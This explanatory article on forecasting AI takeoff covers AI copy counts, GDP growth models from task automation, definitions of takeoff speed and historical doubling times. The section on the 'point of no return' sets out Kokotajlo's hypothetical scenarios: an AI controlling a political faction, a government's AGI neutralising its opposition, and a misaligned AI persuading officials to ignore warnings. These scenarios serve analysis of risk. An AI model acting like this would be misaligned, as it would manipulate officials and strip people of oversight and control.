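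A million copies at 50 times human speed also differ from 50 million at human speed, even if they produce the same number of tokens. The faster copies can finish in a week a long chain of dependent steps that would take a person a year. The slower copies can help only if someone can split the work and combine the results. Epoch AI argued in a July 2026 report that the difficulty of doing this could hold back progress even with millions of automated researchers. Dividing tokens by a person's daily output ignores this difficulty, so the resulting number of workers is best read as an upper bound when the work is hard to split.

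### Today's agents are not AGIs

Li and Bye estimate that the chips shipped through 2027 could run enough DeepSeek agents to match the hours of 8 billion full-time workers. This is close to the 10 billion in Davidson's milestone, but he counts AGIs. Adding more agents doesn't make up for an ability they all lack, such as running a project.

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capabilities index, but none met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee. Denain and colleagues likewise limit their count of workers to tasks that AI can already do, and say that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people.

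An agent count can still help to forecast the number of AGIs if the forecaster states how much more or less memory and computation an AGI would need than a current agent. If an AGI needed the same amount as a leading agent today, the chips in Li and Bye's estimate could run 33 million to 171 million AGIs. If it needed 100 times as much, they could run 330,000 to 1.7 million. If it needed no more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could run almost two billion. The number of chips is now better known than the amount of memory and computation an AGI would need, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the latter.

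### How falling prices change the count

Once AI has reached a given level of capability, running it at that level gets much cheaper. The thirteenfold yearly fall in price that Epoch AI reported in September 2026 is a fall of about 47% per quarter, since four such falls leave about 8% of the original price. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year for leading models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. An older Epoch AI analysis found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with the steepest falls in the most recent year it covered.

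If prices fall at Epoch AI's rate, a developer with a fixed budget could run about 13 times as many copies after a year. Multiplying this by the 3.3-fold growth in chips, to get 43 for the whole world, would count cheaper hardware twice, because it lowers prices and also helps to explain why the world has more chips. If a dollar buys 35% more computation each year and profit margins stay the same, the compute that each copy uses falls by a factor of 13 ÷ 1.35, or 9.6. With 3.3 times as many chips, the world could then run about 32 times as many copies after a year. Gundlach and colleagues' range gives 12 to 24 times.

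At these rates, AGIs would not stay scarce for long. If the world's chips could run 10,000 AGIs when the first one appeared, they could run about 320,000 a year later and 10 million after two years. At the slowest of these rates, they could run about 1.5 million after two years. A system that costs 100 times too much to be worth using would become affordable in 1.8 years if prices fell thirteenfold a year, or in 2.9 years if they fell fivefold.

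These price trends come from benchmarks, and a small model may match an older one's test score without matching it at everything else. An AGI can't have such gaps, so its price could fall more slowly. The trends also apply only after AI has reached a given level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the recent progress on difficult benchmarks came from models that cost more to run, so the price of the best available AI can rise while the price of matching last year's best falls. A forecaster therefore can't use the thirteenfold rate to estimate how many AGIs could run when the first one is built.

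## Calculating GDP growth from automation

To convert a task share into a change in GDP, a forecaster needs a rule for how the outputs of different tasks combine. In the simplest version of Davidson's model, automating 50% of tasks at least doubles GDP, because people move to the remaining tasks. GDP can rise as much as eightfold if enough copies of the AI are running.

### The smallest and largest gain

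Imagine an economy with no machines, in which people spread their time evenly over many equally important tasks. Economists often combine such tasks with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

GDP = (average of *X*^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here *X* is the output of a task relative to its starting level, and ρ (rho) describes how well extra output on one task makes up for a shortage on another. At ρ = 1 the tasks are perfect substitutes. The more negative ρ is, the more the scarcest task limits total output. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives the example of a cotton business whose packaging machine already runs at its limit. Automating the weaving saves labour, but the business can't package more goods.

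Now suppose AI takes over a share *x* of the tasks.

1. Before automation, *X* is 1 for every task, so GDP is 1.
2. The people whom AI replaces move to the remaining tasks. Each of these now has 1/(1 − *x*) times as many people, and its output rises by the same factor.
3. AI produces at least as much per task as people do, since otherwise it wouldn't have replaced them. Output on every task is therefore at least 1/(1 − *x*), and so is GDP.
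4. With unlimited AI, output on the automated tasks becomes infinite. Because ρ is negative, *X*^ρ falls to zero for those tasks, and only the human tasks still count in the average. GDP is then [(1 − *x*) × (1/(1 − *x*))^ρ]^(1/ρ), which simplifies to 1/(1 − *x*)^(1 − 1/ρ).

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. He based the guess on evidence he calls only weakly relevant, so the table also gives the upper bound for two other values of ρ.

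| Share automated | Lower bound | Upper bound, ρ = −1 | Upper bound, ρ = −0.5 | Upper bound, ρ = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 1.56x | 1.95x | 3.05x |
| 50% | 2x | 4x | 8x | 32x |
| 75% | 4x | 16x | 64x | 1,024x |

Where GDP falls between the bounds depends on how many copies of the AI run. If AI has automated half the tasks and produces ten times as much on each as people do on theirs, GDP is 4.6 times its original level at ρ = −0.5. If AI produces 100 times as much, GDP is 6.6 times its original level. A tenfold error in the number of copies therefore changes GDP much less than it changes a count of digital workers, at least until AI can do every task. At 100% automation, human tasks no longer limit output, and GDP in this simple economy rises in proportion to the number of AIs.

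The lower bound also depends on displaced people finding other work immediately, as Davidson assumes. If AI automates half the tasks and the people who did them stay unemployed, the remaining tasks have no more workers than before. GDP might not rise at all in that case, and even unlimited AI would raise it only fourfold instead of eightfold.

### Levels and growth rates

These factors compare two levels of GDP. They don't give a growth rate until the forecaster adds the time between the two levels:

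annual growth = (later level ÷ earlier level)^(1/years) − 1

Suppose AI goes from automating 20% of tasks to 50% in three years, and firms adopt it immediately. At the lower bound, GDP goes from 1.25 to 2 times its original level, a rise of 60%, or about 17% a year. At the upper bound, it goes from 1.95 to 8 times, or about 60% a year. If the same change took ten years, annual growth would be about 5% at the lower bound and 15% at the upper. These rates are in addition to the growth the economy would have had without AI.

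The range is wider if the supply of AI changes. If AI copies are scarce at the start and vast in number at the end, GDP would go from 1.25 times its original level to 8 times, or 86% growth a year. Later increases in the share of tasks automated also raise GDP more than earlier ones. Going from 20% to 30% raises the lower bound by 14%, whereas going from 80% to 90% doubles it, because people are then concentrated in half as many tasks.

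If the automated share and the number of copies both stop rising, GDP stays at its new level and AI adds no further growth. If only the share stops rising, the answer depends on ρ. The *Takeoff speeds report* includes a simplified version with ρ equal to zero, known as a Cobb-Douglas function, and assumes that half of income goes to physical capital. In that version,

AI's contribution to growth = 0.5 × share of cognitive tasks automated × growth rate of effective compute

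If effective compute grows at an instantaneous rate of 100%, automating 60% of cognitive tasks adds 30% a year to GDP growth for as long as compute keeps growing that fast. GDP has no upper bound in this case, so more AI copies always raise it. With ρ at −0.5, this contribution fades as GDP nears its upper bound.

The Cobb-Douglas version is hard to reconcile with current GDP growth. It implies that automating 10% of cognitive tasks would add about five percentage points to annual growth, but world GDP grows at only about 3% a year. Either AI has automated much less than 10% of these tasks in practice, or the unautomated tasks already limit growth more than this version predicts.

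### Physical capital

The Full Takeoff Model reserves a fixed fraction of tasks for machines and equipment, which neither people nor AI software can replace. This limits GDP even when AI automates all cognitive work. Davidson's summary estimates this limit at about six times the original GDP, which he calls a wild guess, while a footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* estimates it at about four times.

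The ceiling follows from the same CES function. If cognitive output becomes infinite and capital doesn't change, GDP rises by a factor of α^(1/ρ), where α is capital's original share of income. With a share of 50% and a ρ of −0.5, the factor is exactly four. With a share of 41% and the same ρ, it is about six, so a modest change in capital's share can explain the difference.

The capital constraint also lowers the gain from partial automation. With α at 50%, automating 20% of cognitive tasks raises GDP to between 1.11 and 1.36 times its original level, and automating 50% raises it to between 1.37 and 2.18 times. Going from 20% to 50% in three years raises GDP by 7% to 17% a year, compared with 17% to 60% without the constraint.

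The ceiling applies only while capital and technology stay fixed. A richer economy can build more machines, and if machines and AI can do all the work of building them, growth can sustain itself. A technical note from Coefficient Giving models this with the ratio of output to capital. At a ratio of 0.5, producing a dollar of output each year takes two dollars' worth of machines. In the standard model of this kind, growth equals the share of output invested times that ratio, minus depreciation. If the economy invests 30% of its output and machines wear out at 5% a year, it grows at 30% × 0.5 − 5% = 10% a year. If it invests 60%, it grows at 25%. The note adds that land, energy or materials could still limit the expansion.

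Better technology would also raise the ceiling, but the Full Takeoff Model leaves out AI's contribution to research outside chips and AI software. Davidson thinks this omission matters fairly little at first, because doubling the inputs to production doubles output at once, while doubling research effort only doubles the speed of progress, with benefits that build up over years. He says he might be wrong because people eventually want new kinds of goods rather than more of the same ones, and because research faces fewer regulatory and social barriers than selling goods and services does.

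### Tasks AI can't do and delays in adoption

A forecaster can allow for slow adoption by multiplying the share of tasks AI could automate by the share of those tasks that firms have actually automated. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) does this in a model of how rapid AI adoption might cause a recession. It assumes that AI will eventually be able to automate 40% to 80% of tasks. The rest would need physical work, social judgement, new creative ideas or, by law, a human. If AI can automate 60% of tasks, the midpoint of that range, and firms use it for 80% of those tasks, the effective share of tasks automated is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%.

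Under the simple formula without capital, automating 60% of tasks would raise GDP to between 2.5 and 15.6 times its original level, and automating 48% would raise it to between 1.9 and 7.1 times. The 60% figure is rough, partly because Chen bases the range on studies from 2017 and 2023, before AI could do much of what it does now.

If firms automate half of what AI can automate throughout the three-year example, the effective share rises from 10% to 25% instead of from 20% to 50%.

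| Assumptions | Growth from AI, lower bound | Growth from AI, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate adoption, no capital constraint | 17% a year | 60% a year |
| Immediate adoption, fixed capital | 7% a year | 17% a year |
| Half adoption, no capital constraint | 6% a year | 20% a year |
| Half adoption, fixed capital | 3% a year | 8% a year |

The forecast of AI capabilities is the same in every row, but the growth rate varies from 3% to 60%. Inferring a capability forecast from a GDP forecast, or the reverse, therefore requires knowing which row applies.

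Adoption rarely stays constant. If it rose from 10% to 50% over the three years, the effective share would go from 2% to 25%. Without the capital constraint, AI would then add 9% to 31% a year, more than with constant adoption, because firms would be catching up with what AI could already do. Chen uses an S-shaped curve for adoption, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. On such a curve, AI's contribution to growth could peak years after its capabilities stopped improving.

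A two-year safety review delays the gain from automating a task by two years, while a law that permanently reserves the task for people keeps it among the tasks that hold back output. Earlier technologies also took a long time to raise productivity. Electricity took decades, and steam power added only 0.2% a year for 20 years and then 0.38% a year for another 20, according to Inference Magazine.

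Because the Full Takeoff Model has no such delay, its growth figures become extreme near full automation. Ten years before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks, the median doubling time of world output in Davidson's simulations is 21 years. It falls to 8.4 years when five years remain, 2.4 years when two remain and 0.7 years in the final year. Doubling output in 0.7 years would require firms to reorganise most of the world's work within months.

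A production function also assumes that someone buys what the economy can produce. Chen argues that AI could cause a recession in which this assumption fails. Workers who lose their jobs to AI would spend less, which would reduce firms' profits and push them to replace more workers. New jobs, or government payments to people without work, could break this cycle. The paper is a stress test and doesn't estimate how likely such a recession is, but it gives one reason GDP could fall below the lower bound.

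### Other ways to make the conversion

Daron Acemoglu's estimate uses a much simpler formula:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's costs in affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

For example, if tasks that account for 5% of costs become 15% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.75%. Over ten years, that is less than 0.1% a year, about the size of Acemoglu's result. If tasks that account for 20% of costs become 35% cheaper, productivity rises by 7%, or 0.7% a year. These inputs are only illustrations, but Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also estimated 0.7 percentage points a year using the same formula.

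Davidson's lower bound and Acemoglu's formula are closely related. If the economy uses tasks in fixed proportions and automation cuts the cost of a share *x* of them by a fraction *s*, total output can rise to

1/(1 − *xs*)

times its original level. When *xs* is small, the gain is close to Acemoglu's *x* times *s*. When AI costs almost nothing to run, *s* is close to 1 and the result is Davidson's 1/(1 − *x*). So for the same 20% of tasks, a cost saving of 15% raises output by about 3%, while a saving of nearly 100% raises it by 25%.

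Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, start from the opposite extreme, where *s* is initially zero. In their model, a firm automates a task as soon as a machine becomes as cheap as a person, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do, by at least three percentage points a year across the sectors they studied. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, the economy's productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower.

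The paper uses ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms automated in each year, a method it calls "heroic". It also says that it is preliminary and that its numbers may change.

Jones and Tonetti, like Davidson, use a CES function in which tasks substitute poorly for one another. They call the scarce tasks "weak links", because total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest one. They simulate a future in which automation speeds up research and research leads to more automation. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

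Much of the disagreement between these models is about the size of *s* when AI takes over a task. In the historical calibration, machines improve three percentage points a year faster than people, so the cost of a newly automated task takes about 23 years to fall to half that of human labour. If AI prices instead fell thirteenfold a year, as Epoch AI found on five benchmarks, a task that AI does today for the same cost as a person would be 92% cheaper a year later. The gains would then arrive much sooner than the historical calibration implies. But benchmark prices may fall faster than the full cost of getting work done, because someone still has to give the AI information and check its results.

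*GATE* represents more of the economy than any of these formulas. Training compute and the time an AI spends thinking determine which tasks AI can automate and at what cost. The remaining computers run what Epoch AI calls "digital workers", whose output the model combines with human labour, capital and natural resources. *GATE* also includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand capital or compute quickly. If a country tried to double its data centres in a year, it might run short of electricians and transformers and pay more for each centre. These costs spread the gains from automation over a longer period, so a sudden jump in AI's capabilities produces a smaller jump in growth.

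Inference Magazine also built a growth model from the share of tasks AI can automate, how well those tasks replace others, the cost of AI and how concentrated automation is in particular sectors. It estimates that AI will add 3% to 9% a year to growth in the near future, and expects the lower end because of bottlenecks. This matches the last row of the three-year example, with half adoption and fixed capital, although the two calculations use different inputs.

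| Source | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, no capital | AI costs almost nothing, and people change tasks at once | GDP 2 to 8 times as high at 50% automation |
| Davidson, fixed capital | Unlimited AGI but no new machines | GDP about 4 to 6 times as high |
| Acemoglu | Few tasks and modest savings over a decade | Less than 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year |
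| Aghion and Bunel | Same approach with larger inputs | 0.7 percentage points a year |
| Inference Magazine | Partial automation with bottlenecks | 3% to 9% a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | Weak links, machines improve at past rates | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | Whole economy automates as fast as computing | Infinite income around 2060 |

### What economists expect from a given level of AI

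*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 working paper by the Forecasting Research Institute with academic and Federal Reserve co-authors, asked people to forecast the US economy with and without the assumption that AI reaches a stated level by 2030. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, according to beSpacific's summary. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

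The median respondent in each group expected annual GDP growth of 2.5%. That is above the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically forecast for the medium run, but far from explosive.

Even in the Forecasting Research Institute's "moderate" scenario, AI completes coding tasks that would take a person five days and runs partly autonomous research laboratories, and robots can find their way around a home. Economists gave this scenario a 47% chance of being the closest match to 2030, and gave an average chance of 14% to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms all humans at many tasks.

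Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that even in the rapid scenario, economists forecast GDP growth of only 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, up from 2.4% in 2025. They expected total factor productivity growth to rise from 1% to 2% and then 2.5%. But they also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, which would offset part of the productivity gain.

The lower-bound formula can convert these growth forecasts into shares of tasks automated. Growth of 3.5% instead of 2.4% for 25 years would make the economy about 31% larger. Without a capital constraint, automating 23% of tasks would be enough to produce that gain. If capital stayed at the level it would have had without AI, about 44% of tasks would have to be automated. Allowing for the smaller workforce would raise both percentages. The economists' forecast is therefore consistent with people still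 doing much of the paid work in 2050, two decades after AI outperforms everyone at many tasks.

Growth as low as 3.5% is easier to defend for 2030 than for 2050. Firms would have had almost no time to adopt AI that reached the rapid scenario's level only in 2030, and the history of electricity suggests that the first few years would bring small gains. Twenty more years should be enough for firms to do most of the reorganising. For growth to stay at 3.5% that long, either a large part of the economy has to stay closed to AI, or the tasks people still do have to limit output more than Davidson's ρ implies.

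Past growth rates support a low forecast, but they are weak evidence about an economy in which AI can do most cognitive work, because steam, electricity and computers could not. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that, despite those technologies, trend growth in GDP per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year.

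The survey also separated disagreement about AI's capabilities from disagreement about their economic effects. Forecasts of GDP growth in 2030 differed much more among people considering the same scenario than between scenarios. Better forecasts of AI's capabilities would therefore leave most of the disagreement about near-term growth unresolved.

### The assumptions that matter most

The most important assumption changes as automation progresses. While AI has automated only a small share of tasks, output rises by roughly that share times the cost saving, whatever the value of ρ, unless AI produces far more on its tasks than people did. Near-term forecasts therefore differ mainly in their assumptions about how many tasks firms will hand to AI and how much money this will save. Data on adoption and prices can narrow these differences within a few years.

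The value of ρ matters more in the middle of the scale. In the three-year example with immediate adoption and no capital constraint, changing ρ from −0.5 to −1 reduces growth at the upper bound from 60% to 37%. Near full automation, the forecast depends on whether any essential tasks remain for people and on how quickly the economy can build more machines.

Economists can estimate ρ only from changes that have already happened, such as machines becoming somewhat cheaper relative to workers. A thousandfold increase in the supply of cognitive labour would be far outside that range. Tasks may substitute for each other fairly well when the change is small, but much less well when it is large. A builder can save some materials by planning more carefully, but can't build a house without materials. In a CES function, the elasticity stays the same however large the change is, so the upper bounds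 it gives become less reliable as AI becomes more abundant.

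## Defining takeoff by the growth of world output

Several definitions of takeoff use gross world product, the combined GDP of all countries, instead of task shares. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the most widely used one in 2018. He defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If no such interval comes first, takeoff is fast.

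### The definitions

World output doubles in four years if it grows by about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate, and in one year if it grows by 100%. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be faster than any recorded growth in world output, and he has compared it to the Industrial Revolution sped up 10 to 100 times. It is slow only in the sense that AI would change the economy a great deal for several years before changing it beyond recognition. He expects the same pattern at other speeds, such as an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one.

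The *Takeoff speeds report* turns this idea into a ratio by dividing each doubling time by the next. If successive doublings take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was a ratio of about 2. His *Hyperbolic growth* illustrates this with doublings that take 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1 years, though he had little idea whether the sequence would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. Davidson expects a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2. He puts the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%, but also finds it plausible that every ratio stays below 2.

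The two tests can classify the same takeoff differently. Suppose doubling times fall from 24 years to 4 and then to 1. The four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling, so takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. But the drop from 24 to 4 is sixfold, which Davidson counts as fast.

Davidson also measures the time it takes annual growth to rise from 5% to 20%. He chose 5% because it is well above the recent 3%, and 20% because he expects people to struggle to keep up with events at that speed. In his data, growth last exceeded 5% in a single year in 2006, and the five-year average last exceeded it in 1974. He counts only growth caused mainly by new technology, which excludes recovery from a war or disaster. A number of years is easier to understand than a ratio of doubling times, but this measure depends on two fairly arbitrary endpoints.

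Ajeya Cotra defines a level of AI, which she calls transformative AI, rather than a speed of takeoff. It is software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. From a starting rate of 3% a year, growth would rise to about 30%.

| Definition | What a forecaster has to know | Observable? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's slow takeoff | Whether a four-year doubling ends before the first one-year doubling starts | Yes, in retrospect |
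| Davidson's ratio | How long successive doublings take | Yes, once each doubling is complete |
| Davidson's 5% to 20% | Annual growth and its main cause | Yes, apart from the judgement about the cause |
| Cotra's tenfold acceleration | How fast the economy would grow with every profitable use of AI | No |

Cotra's definition measures AI capability in units of growth, so AI could meet it while regulation held actual growth at 3%. Forecasts from the Full Takeoff Model are hypothetical in the same way, even when they use the observable 5% to 20% measure, because the model includes no delay in adoption.

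A different weakness of the observable definitions is that they give results late. Nobody could confirm a fast takeoff until world output had doubled within a year. If an AI disaster destroyed the economy while growth was still 3%, none of the three observable measures would ever give a result.

### Historical doubling times

Davidson calculated past ratios from estimates of world output that David Roodman, an economic researcher, compiled. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* describes long-run growth in these estimates as faster than exponential. On average, the larger the world economy became, the less time it took to double.

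| Period ending | Doubling time (years) | Equivalent yearly growth | Previous doubling time ÷ this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1,055 | 0.07% | 0.5 |
| 1500 | 539 | 0.13% | 2.0 |
| 1820 | 223 | 0.3% | 2.4 |
| 1870 | 83 | 0.8% | 2.7 |
| 1913 | 33 | 2.1% | 2.5 |
| 1940 | 31 | 2.3% | 1.1 |
| 1962 | 26 | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| 1977 | 15 | 4.7% | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 23 | 3.1% | 0.7 |
| 2019 | 19 | 3.7% | 1.2 |

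In Davidson's figures, which go back to 5000 BC, no ratio before 1100 exceeds 2.3. The ratios for the four periods from 1100 to 1913 run from about 2 to 2.7, and the five since then are all below 2. Even the Industrial Revolution therefore stayed well below his threshold of 4 for a fast takeoff.

The periods in the table aren't exact doublings. For example, at a doubling time of 83 years, output would have grown by about half in the 50 years from 1820 to 1870. The ratios compare average growth between dates for which Roodman has figures, so different dates would give somewhat different ratios.

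Christiano's list in *Hyperbolic growth* counts whole doublings and uses estimates by a different economist, Brad DeLong. Starting from the year 0, the doublings took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years. The largest ratio of one doubling time to the next is 3, for the doubling that ended in 1765. One ratio after 1913 is exactly 2, for the doubling that ended in 1960. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that DeLong's series leaves out the benefit of a greater variety of goods, so it shows slower growth than a series that includes it.

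To find precedents for a fast takeoff, Daniel Kokotajlo searched world output estimates for the research group AI Impacts. He looked for any doubling in *n* years that came before the economy had ever doubled in 4*n* years, and he found two:

- Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BC but had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years.
- Output doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, and there is no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The data for this period are sparse, so this case is less certain.

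The 300 years after 1300 came close to meeting this definition. World output doubled in that time, and it hadn't doubled in the previous 1,200 years. But it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. World output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so some of the growth after 1300 was recovery.

Both precedents date from around the spread of farming. Nobody has real output data for that era, so researchers estimate its output largely from guesses about population. The precedents show that growth can accelerate faster than Christiano's definition of slow takeoff allows, but they provide little evidence about whether a modern economy could double in a year, since each of those doublings took at least a thousand years.

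The long-run acceleration is also weak evidence that growth will speed up again. According to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, models that extrapolate this acceleration may stop predicting explosive growth if a key parameter is estimated from more recent data. These models probably also overstate how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times. A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that the world economy grew by about 6% a year in 1965 but only about 3.5% three doublings later. A slowdown lasting that many doublings seems to have no precedent.

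### When AI output triples every year

GDP could jump suddenly even if AI improved steadily. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post, argues that AI output could grow faster than the rest of the economy for years and still be too small to affect GDP until shortly before it took over. In the comments, Christiano replied and raised his probability of fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%.

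His reply models AI as a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

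Total output nearly doubles over the first four years and then doubles in the fifth. Human output would have to grow by only about 0.6% a year to complete the four-year doubling, and it normally grows faster, so takeoff narrowly counts as slow. But the economy takes only about 1.3 years to go from 5% to 20% growth. The change from a four-year doubling to a one-year doubling is also fourfold, which Davidson counts as fast.

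Faster growth in AI output makes takeoff fail Christiano's test. If *H* is human output and *A* is AI output, which multiplies by *k* each year, then total output first doubles within a year when

*kA* + *H* = 2(*A* + *H*), or *A* = *H* ÷ (*k* − 2)

At *k* = 3, AI has to match human output before the one-year doubling starts. At *k* = 5, it has to reach only a third of human output, so the one-year doubling starts before AI has had time to produce a four-year doubling.

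| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when the one-year doubling starts | Growth over the previous four years, human output constant | The same, human output growing 3% a year | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 200% of human output | 185% | 213% | Slow |
| 3-fold | 100% | 98% | 119% | Slow if human output grows slightly |
| 4-fold | 50% | 50% | 67% | Fast |
| 5-fold | 33% | 33% | 49% | Fast |
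| 10-fold | 13% | 13% | 26% | Fast |

The second column assumes constant human output. If human output grows by 3% a year, the dividing line is about 3.2-fold growth in AI output. If AI output doubles each year and human output stays constant, total output approaches a one-year doubling but never reaches it.

Christiano thought the output of general-purpose AI was growing more than threefold a year when he wrote, which would mean a fast takeoff if nothing changed. However, he expected several things to slow takeoff. People and AI produce more together than separately, so AI would raise output earlier. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that this effect, combined with AI's difficulty with long tasks, would be enough to make takeoff clearly slow. Computers and other capital would also grow more slowly than AI labour, and investment in AI could not keep rising as fast as it was.

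Other forces could make takeoff faster. Few people work on AI research, but AI companies might use half of their AI for it. Progress could then speed up once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. One reader also rejected the argument that people and AI would gain much from working together, expecting the gains to be negligible.

Christiano thought the biggest question was how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. He thought that tens of trillions of dollars a year would make a slow takeoff very likely. If revenue reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the speed of takeoff would depend strongly on how investors valued AI. The reported revenue run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic total about $135 billion, which is in this lower range. But the test applies to revenue just before AI becomes transformative, so these figures don't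 settle the question.

He also expected takeoff would probably be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending on how much AI research counts relative to other mental work. Valuing research more highly makes AI's contribution large earlier, so takeoff looks slower.

### The point of no return

Growth in world output may also speed up too late to serve as a warning. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that forecasters should care about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He thinks this point could easily come before growth speeds up.

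He argues that growth and a point of no return would both be effects of better AI, but they may require different abilities, and each ability may take a different amount of time to have its effect. To speed up the world economy, firms have to design products, test them, build factories and compete with established businesses. AI also has to be cheaper than people in many jobs. By contrast, a single AI that costs $1 million a day to run might be enough to control a political faction. Its running costs of $365 million a year would be too small to notice in world GDP.

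Kokotajlo lists other ways the point of no return could come first. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it. AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on how to make AI safe. A misaligned AI might only have to convince officials to keep ignoring the people who warn about it, which is probably easier than transforming the economy.

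He doesn't claim that these scenarios are certain, or that the point of no return must come first. In another of his examples, a government combines its country's largest computing centres and builds a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI soon neutralises its opposition but is too expensive to change the economy quickly, so world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff would count as slow under Christiano's definition, even though people had almost no time to respond.

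Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it was fairly clear that nobody else could reverse this. But the Industrial Revolution did not begin until around 1760, and growth in world output did not pick up strongly until around 1850.

Christiano disputed this example in the comments, arguing that growth in Europe was already unusual by 1700 and that data for single countries are more reliable than estimates for the world. The population of the United Kingdom grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39% between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76% between 1700 and 1820. Even the first rate is high by the standards of earlier history, because a population growing that fast for 6,000 years would become more than 4,000 times as large.

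Kokotajlo conceded that the colonial example supported his case less than he had thought, and that GDP in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP. He still thought it plausible that the point of no return would come before growth accelerated. His general argument depends on how quickly AI could gain political or military power compared with how quickly firms could adopt it, not on the colonial example. Christiano expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, which would reduce the delay before growth. But shorter cycles wouldn't have this effect if governments or AI companies kept the most capable systems to themselves.

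New technology can even lower measured output at first. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt have described how firms had to go through costly reorganisation to use steam engines, electric dynamos and computers before productivity rose. If a company moves a tenth of its staff from revenue-earning work to rebuilding its processes around AI for a year, it may sell less that year. Growth can therefore be weak while AI progresses rapidly, and an observer who waited for GDP to rise could miss that progress.

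Davidson accepts that GDP lags behind capabilities, but the *Takeoff speeds report* still uses it as a measure of impact because it correlates with military power, technological progress and the economy's total capacity to produce. He also expects growth to stay steady or slow down without advanced AI, apart from a few possible breakthroughs such as radical biotechnology. He thinks it would be reasonable to credit AI if growth accelerated without another obvious cause.

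This is a good reason to measure growth, but it doesn't make growth a reliable warning. The correlation between GDP and military power could fail in the cases that worry Kokotajlo, such as when a government hoards its best AI. He would instead judge takeoff by factors such as whether smaller failures give warning and whether many groups have advanced AI. In the comments, he called AI companies' share prices a significantly better indicator than world GDP, though still not a great one.

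### Errors in measured output

GDP can also misrepresent how much AI has changed production, because it combines thousands of goods into one number. Suppose a fixed basket of goods costs $100, and AI makes half of it ten times cheaper. The basket then costs $55, so the same income buys 1.8 times as much. If AI instead makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50, and the same income buys almost twice as much. The two gains look similar, even though the affected goods end up a thousand times cheaper in the second case than in the first.

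Statistical offices can reduce this problem by updating the basket as people's spending changes. If people kept spending half their money on the cheaper goods, a continuously updated index would show a 3.2-fold gain in the first case and a 100-fold gain in the second. But people often spend a smaller share of their money on goods that become very cheap, in which case further price cuts add little to measured output. Adding up GDP this way is reasonable for judging how much better off consumers are, but misleading for judging how powerful AI has become.

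The AI industry's output is hard to measure for a related reason. A dollar spent on computing buys more as chips improve, so spending understates the growth in what the industry produces, as Conversable Economist's *Is GDP failing to capture AI* (2026) explains. Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimated that the AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025. Adjusted for quality, American AI production grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026). Better algorithms contributed the most to this growth, ahead of more efficient hardware and additional data centres.

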